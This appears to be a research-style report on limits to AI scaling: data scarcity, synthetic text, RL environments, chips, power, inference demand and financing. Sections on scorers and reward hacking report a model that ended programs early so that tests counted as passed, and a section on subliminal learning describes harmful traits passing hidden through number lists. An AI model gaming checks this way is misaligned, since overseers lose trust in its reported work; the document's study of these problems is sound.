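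The main problem with this approach is the amount of compute it needs. Training a single 1.4-billion-parameter model for eight passes over 200 million tokens takes about 1.3e19 FLOP. That is roughly 1,100 times as much as one pass over the same text with a model sized at 20 tokens per parameter, and the ensemble needs at least five times as much as the single large model. Ensembles also take a lot of compute to serve, though Kim and colleagues compressed eight small models into one and kept 83% of the improvement.

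A developer that already needs all its chips for one run can't use thousands of times more compute to reduce the amount of text it needs. The methods are more useful for specialised text that is scarce. When Kim and colleagues gave an existing model extra training in mathematics, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens slightly outscored a single model trained on 73 billion.

Multiples like these also make small improvements look large. In a contest described in *q0* (2026), entrants try to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens with no limit on compute. One baseline matches a reference model trained on a billion tokens, so it counts as ten times more data-efficient. At that point the reference model needs 40% more text to lower its loss from 3.05 to 2.97, so a small difference in an entry's loss can make a large difference in its multiple.

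### Do diffusion models learn more from scarce text?

A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token. The training software hides different tokens on every pass, so the model gets a new exercise from the same text.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary ones on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. On 100 million tokens, the ordinary models did best after 50 passes and the diffusion models after 500. They estimated R* at about 500 for diffusion models and 15 for ordinary ones. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar advantage at a larger scale. Their 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model, trained on about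 1.5 trillion tokens by repeating 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, overtook an ordinary model trained with matching settings.

Much of this advantage may come from giving the ordinary models too little weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a diffusion model with the usual setting reached a loss of 3.60, well below the ordinary model's 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. The researchers regard these results as comparable because the two kinds of loss are not measured in quite the same way. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to hiding tokens, which developers can also do with ordinary models.

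Ni and colleagues disagree, because they found that adding noise to the ordinary model's inputs and parameters helped but did not close the gap. Their test used far more data than the 100 million tokens in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, so the question is still open at larger scales. A developer can get part of the benefit without changing the kind of model it trains. Xu and colleagues hid some tokens during ordinary training and estimate that this was worth about 1.3 times as much unique text, on top of strong weight decay. The method takes extra compute because the model has to process both a clean and a masked copy of each passage.

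### How do models write training text?

Developers produce synthetic text in several ways. In rewriting, a model turns a real web page into something like a textbook passage, a list of questions and answers, or a tutorial, and most of the facts come from the page. In generation from scratch, the model gets only a topic or no prompt at all, so both the facts and the mistakes come from its own training.

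Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can learn from text the teacher wrote or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Distillation overlaps with training on machine-written data, since a student trained on textbooks written by a stronger model is also learning by distillation.

Rewriting can recover text that filters would throw away. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, note that the strictest filters for English web text remove 90% of it. They kept more by using looser filters and having models rephrase some of the text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German test in which an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote 84 billion tokens of weaker web text into 73 billion tokens in the style of textbooks and blogs. A model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained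 on better original pages.

In the largest set of controlled tests, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens while varying the prompt, the rewriting model and the source pages (*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026). Text rewritten as tables, maths problems, FAQs and tutorials worked better than carefully selected web text. Using rewriting models with more than a billion parameters brought no further benefit, but the choice of original text to mix in made a substantial difference.

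If a billion-parameter model is good enough, rewriting takes little compute. Reading 100 trillion tokens and writing another 100 trillion would take about 4e23 FLOP, or less than 0.01% of the hypothetical run's compute. Even if generation used chips 20 times less efficiently than training, it would take well under 1% of the run's chip time. It is harder to estimate how many useful versions of one page a model can write.

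### How much does synthetic text help?

A fair test gives every model the same number of training tokens. One model repeats a small set of real text, another adds synthetic text made from that set, and a third trains on as much fresh text as it can use. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses this design with models of up to 6 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, only 50 billion of them unique. Models trained with synthetic text did better than those that only repeated the real text.

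*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports larger benefits. At 400 million parameters, its synthetic text raised average benchmark scores by 7.5 to 9.6% compared with repeating real text, depending on how much real text was available. At 2 billion parameters, the gain was 7.6%, and the model also scored higher than one trained on fresh text.

Fresh text usually contains more information than rewritten text, so it needs explaining when a model trained on synthetic text scores higher on benchmarks. One likely reason is that rewriting removes clutter and makes the same fact easier to learn. Another is that benchmarks consist largely of short questions, which rewritten text may resemble more closely than ordinary web pages do. In the second case, the score would overstate how much the model had learned.

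Two 2026 papers model synthetic text in ways that lead to different forecasts. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* counts each repeated or synthetic token as between 0 and 1 fresh token, so synthetic text can add to a limited supply but is never worth more than fresh text, token for token. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* lets the lowest loss a model can reach depend on the share of rewritten text in its training data. If a high share raises that minimum, adding more rewritten text won't lower it.

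*BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from a company that sells data curation, also reports good results with synthetic data. In its tests, models trained on the company's synthetic dataset scored higher on average than models trained on NVIDIA's, by 3.1 points at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 points at 3 billion and 2.6 points at 8 billion. The results show that how synthetic data is made matters, and that the gains persist as models grow, at least to 8 billion parameters.

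Developers already use synthetic text at a much larger scale. About half the tokens in the dataset for Trinity Large, the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, were synthetic. This shows that a large run can work with such a mix, but measuring how much the synthetic half contributed would require a matching run on real text. A planner could reasonably assume that rewriting will make a limited stock of text go several times further, as it did in the small tests, but no published test shows this for a run that needs more than 100 trillion tokens.

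### Does training on model output ruin later models?

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning about model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on real text, then trained each of several successive models on the previous one's output. Rare content disappeared first, and the later models produced increasingly repetitive and meaningless text.

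A simpler example shows why errors build up. Suppose a statistician estimates the average height in a city from 100 people, then throws the data away and invents 100 new heights around that estimate. A second statistician estimates the average from the invented heights, and so on. Each generation adds a new sampling error to the earlier ones, so after ten generations the expected squared error is ten times as large as at the start.

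The result changes if everyone keeps the earlier data. The second statistician then works with 200 heights, half of them real, and the tenth with 1,000. New errors carry less and less weight in the growing pool, so the expected squared error is only 1.55 times the original after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65 times. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with language models, which got worse when synthetic data replaced the real data but not when it was added to the real data.

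Kim and colleagues point out that those comparisons did not match the amount of compute or data. In their test, a 300-million-parameter model generated text, and a new model of the same size trained on a mix of that text and the original. The new model did clearly better than the first. The test covers only one round of training on generated text, but it is good evidence that a developer can train on a model's output without harming the new model if it keeps the real text.

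Collapse is therefore a risk mainly for developers that lose their human-written text or can't recognise it. A developer with copies of the web from before 2023 has a large stock of such text. New pages can be more of a problem, because text about recent events is increasingly mixed with text from models. Keeping old data limits the damage but doesn't supply new facts.

### Why tasks are a separate shortage

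People can't write enough new text on commission to supply a large pretraining run. If writers earned $50 an hour and produced 1,000 words an hour, a trillion tokens would cost about $38 billion, several times as much as the chips for the invented run. Developers instead pay people to create tasks that a model can practise many times.

A reinforcement learning environment combines a place to work, a set of tasks and a scorer, or grader. For a programming task, the environment might contain a code repository and tools to edit it. The scorer then runs tests on the result. SuperAnnotate, which sells data services, also describes simulated versions of Salesforce, a customer-management program, in which a model must update a record after a call or produce a sales report.

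These environments can be expensive. SuperAnnotate cites an Epoch AI finding that a convincing copy of the workplace chat program Slack costs more than $300,000. If the copy supports 1,000 tasks, that adds more than $300 to the cost of each, not counting pay for the experts who write the tasks and check the answers.

Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates $480 of compute per task in each run, assuming a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Five uses would bring the total to $2,400, so a developer that saves $100 by buying a worse task could waste thousands of dollars of compute.

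Mechanize has an interest in this argument because it sells environments. The price it uses, $15 per million tokens, is closer to what customers pay than to what a developer spends to run its own model. At a tenth of that price, the compute for five uses would cost $240, and cheaper tasks would look more sensible. The number of tokens per attempt is also an extrapolation, based on attempts growing fivefold in length each year.

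The same example shows why a forecast in tokens misses a shortage of tasks. With 64 attempts per task and 500,000 tokens per attempt, 100,000 tasks produce 3.2 trillion tokens in a single run. The model writes nearly all of these tokens and can write as many more as the developer's chips allow, but people still have to supply the tasks and a reliable way to score each one.

Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. In the kind of training Mechanize describes, a model makes 64 attempts at the same task and learns by comparing their scores. If all 64 get the same score, it learns nothing. A model that succeeds 50% of the time will almost always produce both successes and failures. Once it succeeds 99% of the time, all 64 attempts succeed in just over half of cases, and the compute spent on them is wasted. The developer then needs harder tasks, which require scarcer experts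 to write.

For these reasons, a useful forecast would count working tasks by subject and difficulty, and the hours of expert time needed to replace them. Nobody publishes such a forecast for the leading developers. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* gives the best public evidence about supply. For it, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Epoch AI, which published the interviews, reports growing demand for tasks that involve office work, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. The interviewees found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering quality, mainly because they had to coordinate many task writers and check their work.

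### How do builders check a scorer?

A scorer can fail by rejecting correct work or by accepting bad work. A builder can check whether it rejects correct work by submitting several different correct solutions, all of which should pass. Cases where it accepts bad work are harder to find because there are many more ways to do a task badly. To look for them, the builder can submit deliberately wrong answers, let a model attempt the task many times, and have an expert read the highest-scoring attempts.

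Invisible Technologies, another seller of training data, recommends attacking a scorer like this before training starts. Once training starts, if a model finds a loophole in one attempt out of 64 and that attempt scores highest, the model becomes more likely to use it again. A test that tries the task ten times would usually miss a loophole this rare.

Checking therefore takes expert time, which is also needed to write tasks. A developer can buy twice as many tasks by checking each one half as carefully, but its task count will not reflect the drop in checking.

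### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Synthetic text can pass traits from one model to another even when the text doesn't visibly contain them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They trained a student model on the numbers alone. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes named the same animal as its favourite, although the training data never mentioned it.

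Cloud and colleagues also tested a teacher that gave harmful answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but students trained on the remaining numbers still gave some harmful answers. A developer that screens synthetic data for harmful words or topics could therefore miss this kind of problem.

The effect depends on the two models sharing a base model, meaning that they started their later training from the same parameters. When Cloud and colleagues used a teacher and a student with different base models, the trait generally did not pass on. Imitating the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's parameters in the direction the teacher's moved, but only if both models started from the same parameters.

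This condition limits the risk in pretraining, where a new model normally starts from random parameters. The risk is greater after pretraining, when a developer uses one version of a model to write training examples for another version with the same base. A student model can also pick up a teacher's visible habits and errors through ordinary imitation of its text, even if the two models have different bases.

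The hidden effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a cheaper form of training that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed. If that is right, developers that update all of a model's parameters face less risk. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them for customers. The LoRA explanation rests on tests of open-weight models, so it remains unconfirmed for OpenAI's.

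### What flawed scorers teach

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to produce bad work if the scorer accepts it, a problem researchers call reward hacking. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at OpenAI. During training on programming tasks, a model learned to end the program before all the tests had run instead of writing working code, because the scorer counted the early exit as success.

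The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a main test of an environment's quality, and said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision. Several of them sell environments and benefit if good ones are thought hard to make, but the buyers, who would have reason to dispute this, agreed. The interviews show that the problem is common, but not how often a model trained on flawed tasks later cheats in real use.

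None of these studies shows that a shortage of data causes hidden traits or reward hacking, so the connection is an inference. A developer short of text has more reason to train on a model's output, and one short of tasks has more reason to accept poorly checked ones. But developers would probably use both kinds of data even if human text were plentiful, because training on rewritten text can produce higher benchmark scores than training on web pages, and because a model can't practise running tests on its own code by reading. A study could test the inference by tracking the share of tasks one developer rejects as its deadlines approach. If that share fell while the faults per task rose, scarcity would be a likely cause.

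## Which input runs short first?

Forecasts of chips, electricity and text come in different units, so comparing them directly doesn't show which will run short first. Analysts get around this by converting each supply into the largest training run it would allow, measured in FLOP:

largest feasible run = the smallest of the runs that power, chips, data and latency each allow

Epoch AI made a forecast of this kind in 2024 for the year 2030.

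### Four limits for 2030

Epoch AI converted chips into FLOP by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Its central estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run gives 9e29 FLOP, which implies about 130 days of training with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. The conversion for power first divides the gigawatts by the power each chip draws to get the number of chips, then follows similar steps.

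For data, Epoch AI assumed 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest run grows with the square of the number of tokens:

training FLOP = 6 × tokens × (tokens / 20) = 0.3 × tokens²

By this formula, 400 trillion tokens allow a training run of about 5e28 FLOP, and 50 times as many tokens allow 2,500 times as much compute, so the range for data is very wide.

The data estimate includes images and video as well as text. Epoch AI put the internet's stock at about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, this adds roughly 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all the text on the indexed web. But plausible rates range from 2 to 290 tokens, so images and video could add anywhere from 40 trillion to almost 6 quadrillion tokens. They may also do little to improve a model's reasoning. Epoch AI left out synthetic data because research on it was at an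 early stage and the evidence was mixed. It also speculatively estimated that having a strong model write a whole dataset step by step would take about as much compute as training on that dataset.

The table gives 80% ranges for what one developer could use in a single run.

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
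| Power, several linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP (median 9e29) |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | – | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, using about 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. It expected power to be the first limit and chips the second. It considered data the most uncertain limit and latency the most distant. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, which would bring them to 2e29 FLOP in 2030, so Epoch AI was in effect predicting that supply would be sufficient for the trend to continue until then.

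The order of the limits is less certain than the conclusion suggests, because the ranges overlap. If the ranges for power and chips are independent bell curves on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-four chance that chips are a tighter limit than power. The same calculation gives about a one-in-five chance that data is a tighter limit than power. Epoch AI assumed that power and chips tend to grow together because a boom in investment would expand both, which makes chips somewhat less likely to run short before power.

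The power limit may be easier to raise than the chip limit. Epoch AI thought power was more flexible because many companies can build power plants, while very few can build advanced chip factories.

### How latency limits a run

Latency is the time signals need to pass through the model and between chips. A developer can't remove it by adding chips, because each layer of a model has to wait for the result of the layer before. Training software also works through the text in batches and updates the model's parameters after each one, so the batches have to follow one another. The shortest possible run is therefore:

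shortest training time = latency per layer × number of layers × number of batches

In one of Epoch AI's examples, each layer takes at least 120 microseconds per batch, and a batch contains 60 million tokens. A model with 700 trillion parameters would have about 900 layers, so each batch would take at least 0.11 seconds. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run would use 6e31 FLOP and need about 230 million batches. It would last more than nine months, even with extra chips.

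Signals take longer to travel between servers than within one, and at a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, the largest possible nine-month run falls to 7e30 FLOP. Developers can reduce the total delay by using fewer, larger batches, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text improves the model very little. Nobody knows exactly how that threshold grows with model size.

Linking data centres across the United States adds about 110 milliseconds after each batch, which still leaves time for 240 million batches in 300 days. Bandwidth, or how much data the links can carry each second, would limit such a run sooner, at 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. But laying more fibre is cheap compared with the chips.

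For the hypothetical run of 5e27 FLOP, the formula gives a minimum duration of less than three days, even at 400 microseconds per layer. The planned duration is 120 days, so latency is not a practical concern.

### How much of the supply can one developer gather?

The limits for chips and power depend heavily on the share of the supply that one developer can put into a single run. Epoch AI assumed 10 to 40%, with a central figure of 26% based on a developer having a third of all AI chips and using 80% of them for training.

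The 80% figure comes from supposing that a developer splits its compute equally between training and inference in 2029, then quadruples its training compute. In 2030 it would have four units of training for every unit of inference on the previous year's models, so training would take 80% of the total. This calculation allows for no growth in the number of customers and counts all training as one run. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025, and final training runs took only about a tenth of its research spending in 2024.

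The figure of a third also looks high for a single developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used 20 to 30%. Much of the uncertainty is about how long chips take to install after they are sold. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its AI developer, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of that, because Google rents much of it to cloud customers or uses it for other work, such as recommending videos.

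If the largest developer has 12% of the supply and puts 80% of that into one run, the run gets about 10% of the supply instead of 26%. The chip limit then falls from 9e29 to about 3.5e29 FLOP, and available power falls from 8 GW to 3 GW, enough for about 1e29 FLOP. The 2024 conclusion would be too high by a factor of two, which is small compared with the range. But the developer would still have to stop most of its other work during the run.

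Recent runs have used a much smaller share of installed capacity, about 2.5% for a leading run according to Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*. That report, which Google DeepMind commissioned, updates the forecast for 2030 to runs of about 1e29 FLOP that draw roughly 10 GW. This is half the computation of the 2024 forecast but considerably more power, which may be partly because the runs are shorter. The 2024 forecast assumed a run of about seven months, while the newer report suggests that leading runs have settled at around two. Under the older forecast's efficiency assumptions, 1e29 FLOP in 60 days would also need about 10 GW.

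The 2025 report projects that training runs will grow four- to fivefold a year while installed capacity grows only 2.3-fold. At 4.5-fold growth, one run's share of capacity would almost double every year, from 2.5% in 2025 to 26% around the start of 2029 and about 70% in 2030, well above the 40% that Epoch AI had treated as a reasonable maximum. However, capacity tripled in 2025, and if it kept tripling every year, the share in 2030 would be only about 19%. The forecast for the largest runs therefore depends on whether capacity keeps growing faster than the 2.3-fold a year in the 2025 report.

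### When would the leading developers use everything?

The same arithmetic applies to the developers' total use of compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, an average of 3.5. The computing power of new chips has been growing 2.5-fold. If the leading developers start with 25% of the supply, their share after t years is:

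share = 25% × (3.5 / 2.5)^t

The developers' share of the AI chip supply would reach 100% after 4.1 years, or early in 2030 counting from the end of 2025. That can't happen, because other companies also need AI chips and would bid for them. Either the developers' growth will slow or the total supply will grow faster.

The date changes a lot with small changes in the growth rates:

| Yearly growth in developers' compute | Yearly growth in world supply | Years from 25% to 100% |
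|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.4 |
| 3.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 4.1 |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 4.8 |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 9.0 |

The observed rates don't measure exactly what the forecast needs. Spending 3.5 times as much would normally buy about 4.5 times as much compute, because chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, but in early 2026 a 30% rise in chip rents cancelled that gain. Sales of new chips can also grow at a different rate from the total number in use, as they did in 2025.

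Developers can raise their share of AI chips by taking over ones that others already have. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Such deals become harder to find as the leading developers' combined share rises.

### Will inference take chips away from training?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce for users. The estimate is for a hypothetical case in which all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia sold by the end of 2025 serve Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. These chips provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

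Chips answer a request in two stages. They first process the whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They then write the answer one token at a time, fetching the model's parameters from memory for each token. When chips serve many users together, they can use each fetch for several answers. A group of requests takes as long as the arithmetic or the data movement, whichever is slower.

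Epoch AI adjusted this theoretical model to match 111 tests on Nvidia chips. For requests of 8,000 tokens with answers of 1,000, Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200s can generate about 400,000 tokens a second, and all the racks together about 20 billion. The total falls to 6 billion for requests of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents (models that work through programming tasks on their own), and to 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens.

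Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, while the available measures of demand have grown about tenfold a year. When demand overtakes capacity depends mostly on how one measures demand today. By one estimate, AI providers process 5 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output. If eight-ninths of these are input, and capacity starts at 20 billion output tokens a second, demand would catch up in about 3.3 years, in spring 2029. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to, they would want up to 4 billion output tokens a second. With capacity starting at 6 billion, demand would have caught up by May 2026.

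Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in this comparison. Public token counts mix large and small models, and price changes have affected usage. Developers of closed models don't disclose enough about their design to show whether Kimi K2.6 is a good stand-in. Epoch AI's model also leaves out improvements that let smaller AI models do the work of larger ones, which can reduce demand for large models but also create new uses for them. Its growth rate for capacity may already be too low. In November 2026, Epoch AI later estimated that capacity for agents' long requests had grown 4.6-fold in a year, partly because each chip was serving them more efficiently, though this is still less than half the growth rate of demand.

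Other evidence indicates that computing power was already short. Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at busy times, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the nearly $700 billion the largest cloud companies planned to spend would not buy enough computing power to meet demand.

Epoch AI argues in a 2025 report that inference won't crowd out training, because a better-trained model needs less inference to reach the same quality. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times more training lets it do the same work with a tenth of the inference, it needs 10 units for each, and its total falls from 101 to 20. This gives developers a strong reason to keep training, but the calculation assumes a fixed amount of work. A developer with more demand than it can serve must also decide whether better models next year are worth losing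 sales now.

So far, Anthropic has not let inference displace its other work. Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, even though customers wanted more than it could supply.

### Can developers pay for it?

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the cluster for a training run of 2e29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion. In its 2025 report, it considered investment the key uncertainty about whether runs will keep growing.

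In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accept 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but want 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and is repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with room for 1.43 GW of computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents them for Anthropic's use, and Google covers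 some of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. The $4.5 billion lent without a guarantee is good evidence for this, since those lenders rely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the machines. But Anthropic is an unusually attractive borrower, whose revenue had reached a yearly rate of more than $47 billion by May 2026. The guarantees would also protect lenders less in a general slump than if Anthropic alone failed, because a fall in demand for AI would reduce Anthropic's revenue, the resale value of the machines and Broadcom's own sales at the same time.

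Money could become a limit later. At the prices in these deals, the machines and buildings for 6 GW would cost roughly $270 billion, more than five times what Anthropic's lenders have provided. Worldwide investment in AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and took up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that once leading developers can't grow by taking a larger share of the supply, total investment would have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year. It thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

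### Was the 2024 forecast wrong about power?

Chip supply was a tighter limit than power in the two years after the forecast. Epoch AI found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the main limits on chip production in 2025. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from the newsletter techsoda, argues that the packaging shortage eased in 2026, leaving HBM as the main constraint. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that memory grew from 52% of the four largest American chip designers' spending on components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

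This doesn't refute a forecast about 2030, because in 2024 Epoch AI itself named packaging and HBM as the bottlenecks at the time and expected power to become the first limit only as runs grew much larger. The largest publicly known run, which produced xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 400 times as large, and growth of four to five times a year would take about four years to reach it.

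Chips were scarce because demand grew faster than supply, so the shortage doesn't show that supply is behind the forecast. If 100 million H100-equivalents are 26% of the world's stock in 2030, the whole stock is about 385 million, or 19 times what companies had sold by the end of 2025. The stock would have to slightly more than double every year to reach that by the end of 2029, and it tripled in 2025.

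Power has also grown faster than Epoch AI expected. American data centres were already on course to pass the 90 GW it had forecast for 2030. The power of the largest known data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and was about 1.1 GW in mid-2026. If that rate continues, it will reach 5 GW around mid-2028, which is the top of the range forecast in 2024 for a single campus in 2030.

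Both limits are therefore likely to be higher in 2030 than Epoch AI's central estimates, and it is unclear which will be lower. The case for power running short first is somewhat weaker than in 2024, because construction has been faster than forecast and memory makers expect HBM to stay scarce for years. Closer to 2030, idle equipment will be the clearest evidence of which limit is tighter. Developers will have chips with no powered buildings to put them in if power is the tighter limit, or powered buildings that are partly empty if chips are.

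## How do developers decide how much to order, and how do they notice a coming shortfall?

A developer has to order computing capacity one to several years before it knows how much it will need. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said in a May 2026 podcast interview that a company goes out of business if it buys too much compute, and can't serve its customers or keep up with the leading developers if it buys too little (transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). Rao spends 30 to 40% of his time on compute.

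Rapid growth makes it hard to predict how much to order, because small differences in the growth rate compound. Over 18 months, demand grows 21-fold at 4% a week and 45-fold at 5% a week. A few weeks of sales figures would hardly distinguish the two rates, but the faster one requires more than twice as many chips.

Rao calls this widening range of outcomes the "cone of uncertainty". Anthropic picks several points in the range, one to two years ahead, and works out what it would have to buy now for each. It aims towards the top of the range. It also sets a minimum amount of compute for developing models and keeps to it even when that makes it harder to serve customers.

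### Why not buy for the best case?

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the danger of buying too much compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A company that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year from then on and owe $5 trillion over five years. Amodei said nothing could save such a company from bankruptcy if its revenue reached only $800 billion, and with fivefold annual growth it would reach only $250 billion.

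Patel found this caution hard to reconcile with Amodei's prediction that AI could match "a country of geniuses" within one to three years. He argued that anyone who believed this should buy all the compute they could get. Amodei replied that he is confident about the technology but much less sure how soon it will bring in trillions of dollars. He said that could take one or two years after the technology arrives, or conceivably five. He also said that research spending has diminishing returns.

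Patel countered that a developer would still gain from buying $1 trillion of compute if its competitor was doing so. Amodei agreed that it would gain something, but said the gain wouldn't justify the risk of bankruptcy. His argument is convincing against an order of $1 trillion a year, but it doesn't show how much less a developer should order.

### A rule for the size of the order

The standard answer in operations research is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who must decide each morning how many newspapers to buy. The seller loses a sale for each paper too few and wastes money on each paper too many. The best order covers demand up to this percentile:

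percentile = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

Suppose a developer loses $18 billion in profit for every gigawatt it is short and wastes $12 billion on every gigawatt it doesn't need. Under the rule, it should order enough to cover the 60th percentile of demand, because 18 / (18 + 12) = 0.6. If it orders that much, it has a 40% chance of needing one more gigawatt. Buying that gigawatt would bring an expected gain of 0.4 × $18 billion and an expected waste of 0.6 × $12 billion, both of which equal $7.2 billion.

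To turn the percentile into an order, the developer needs a forecast of demand. Suppose the median is 4 GW and the distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of demand follows a bell curve. With a spread of 0.5 (the standard deviation of the logarithm), there is an 80% chance that demand will be between 2.1 and 7.6 GW. A bell curve reaches its 60th percentile 0.253 standard deviations above the middle, so:

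order = 4 GW × e^(0.5 × 0.253) ≈ 4.5 GW

Even if its forecast is perfectly calibrated, this developer will run short 40% of the time. When it does, it will be short by 2.2 GW on average, almost half of what it ordered. A shortage is therefore weak evidence that the developer planned badly.

The surplus cost in the example is realistic, since Amodei puts the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year. The shortage cost is harder to estimate. In the simplified figures he gave Patel, $50 billion of compute for serving customers brings in $150 billion of revenue. At that rate, each missing gigawatt would cost $24 billion in profit, and the order would rise to the 67th percentile, or 5 GW.

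Anthropic's actual margins would justify an even larger order. In the first half of 2026, the company had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion of it, or about 15 cents per dollar, on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware. It kept about 66 cents per dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. The rule then gives 66 / (66 + 15), or about the 81st percentile, which is 6.3 GW in the invented example. But Anthropic earned those margins while it was short of compute. With much more capacity, it would probably have had to lower its prices or take on less profitable customers, so the last gigawatt would have earned less than the average one.

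### What the rule leaves out

A developer can use spare chips for research, whereas an unsold newspaper is worthless the next day. In Amodei's simplified example, a company spends $100 billion on compute, half to serve customers and half for training, and makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand were 40% higher, the company could serve it by moving $20 billion of compute out of research, and its profit would rise to $110 billion. If demand were 40% lower, the company would lose $10 billion but have $70 billion of compute for research instead of $50 billion. A surplus is therefore less wasteful than the rule assumes, as long as the company can pay for it.

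The rule also treats every surplus gigawatt as equally costly, although a large enough surplus would bankrupt the buyer. Holding cash reduces that risk. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Rao said Anthropic raised the money more because of the uncertainty than to cover losses.

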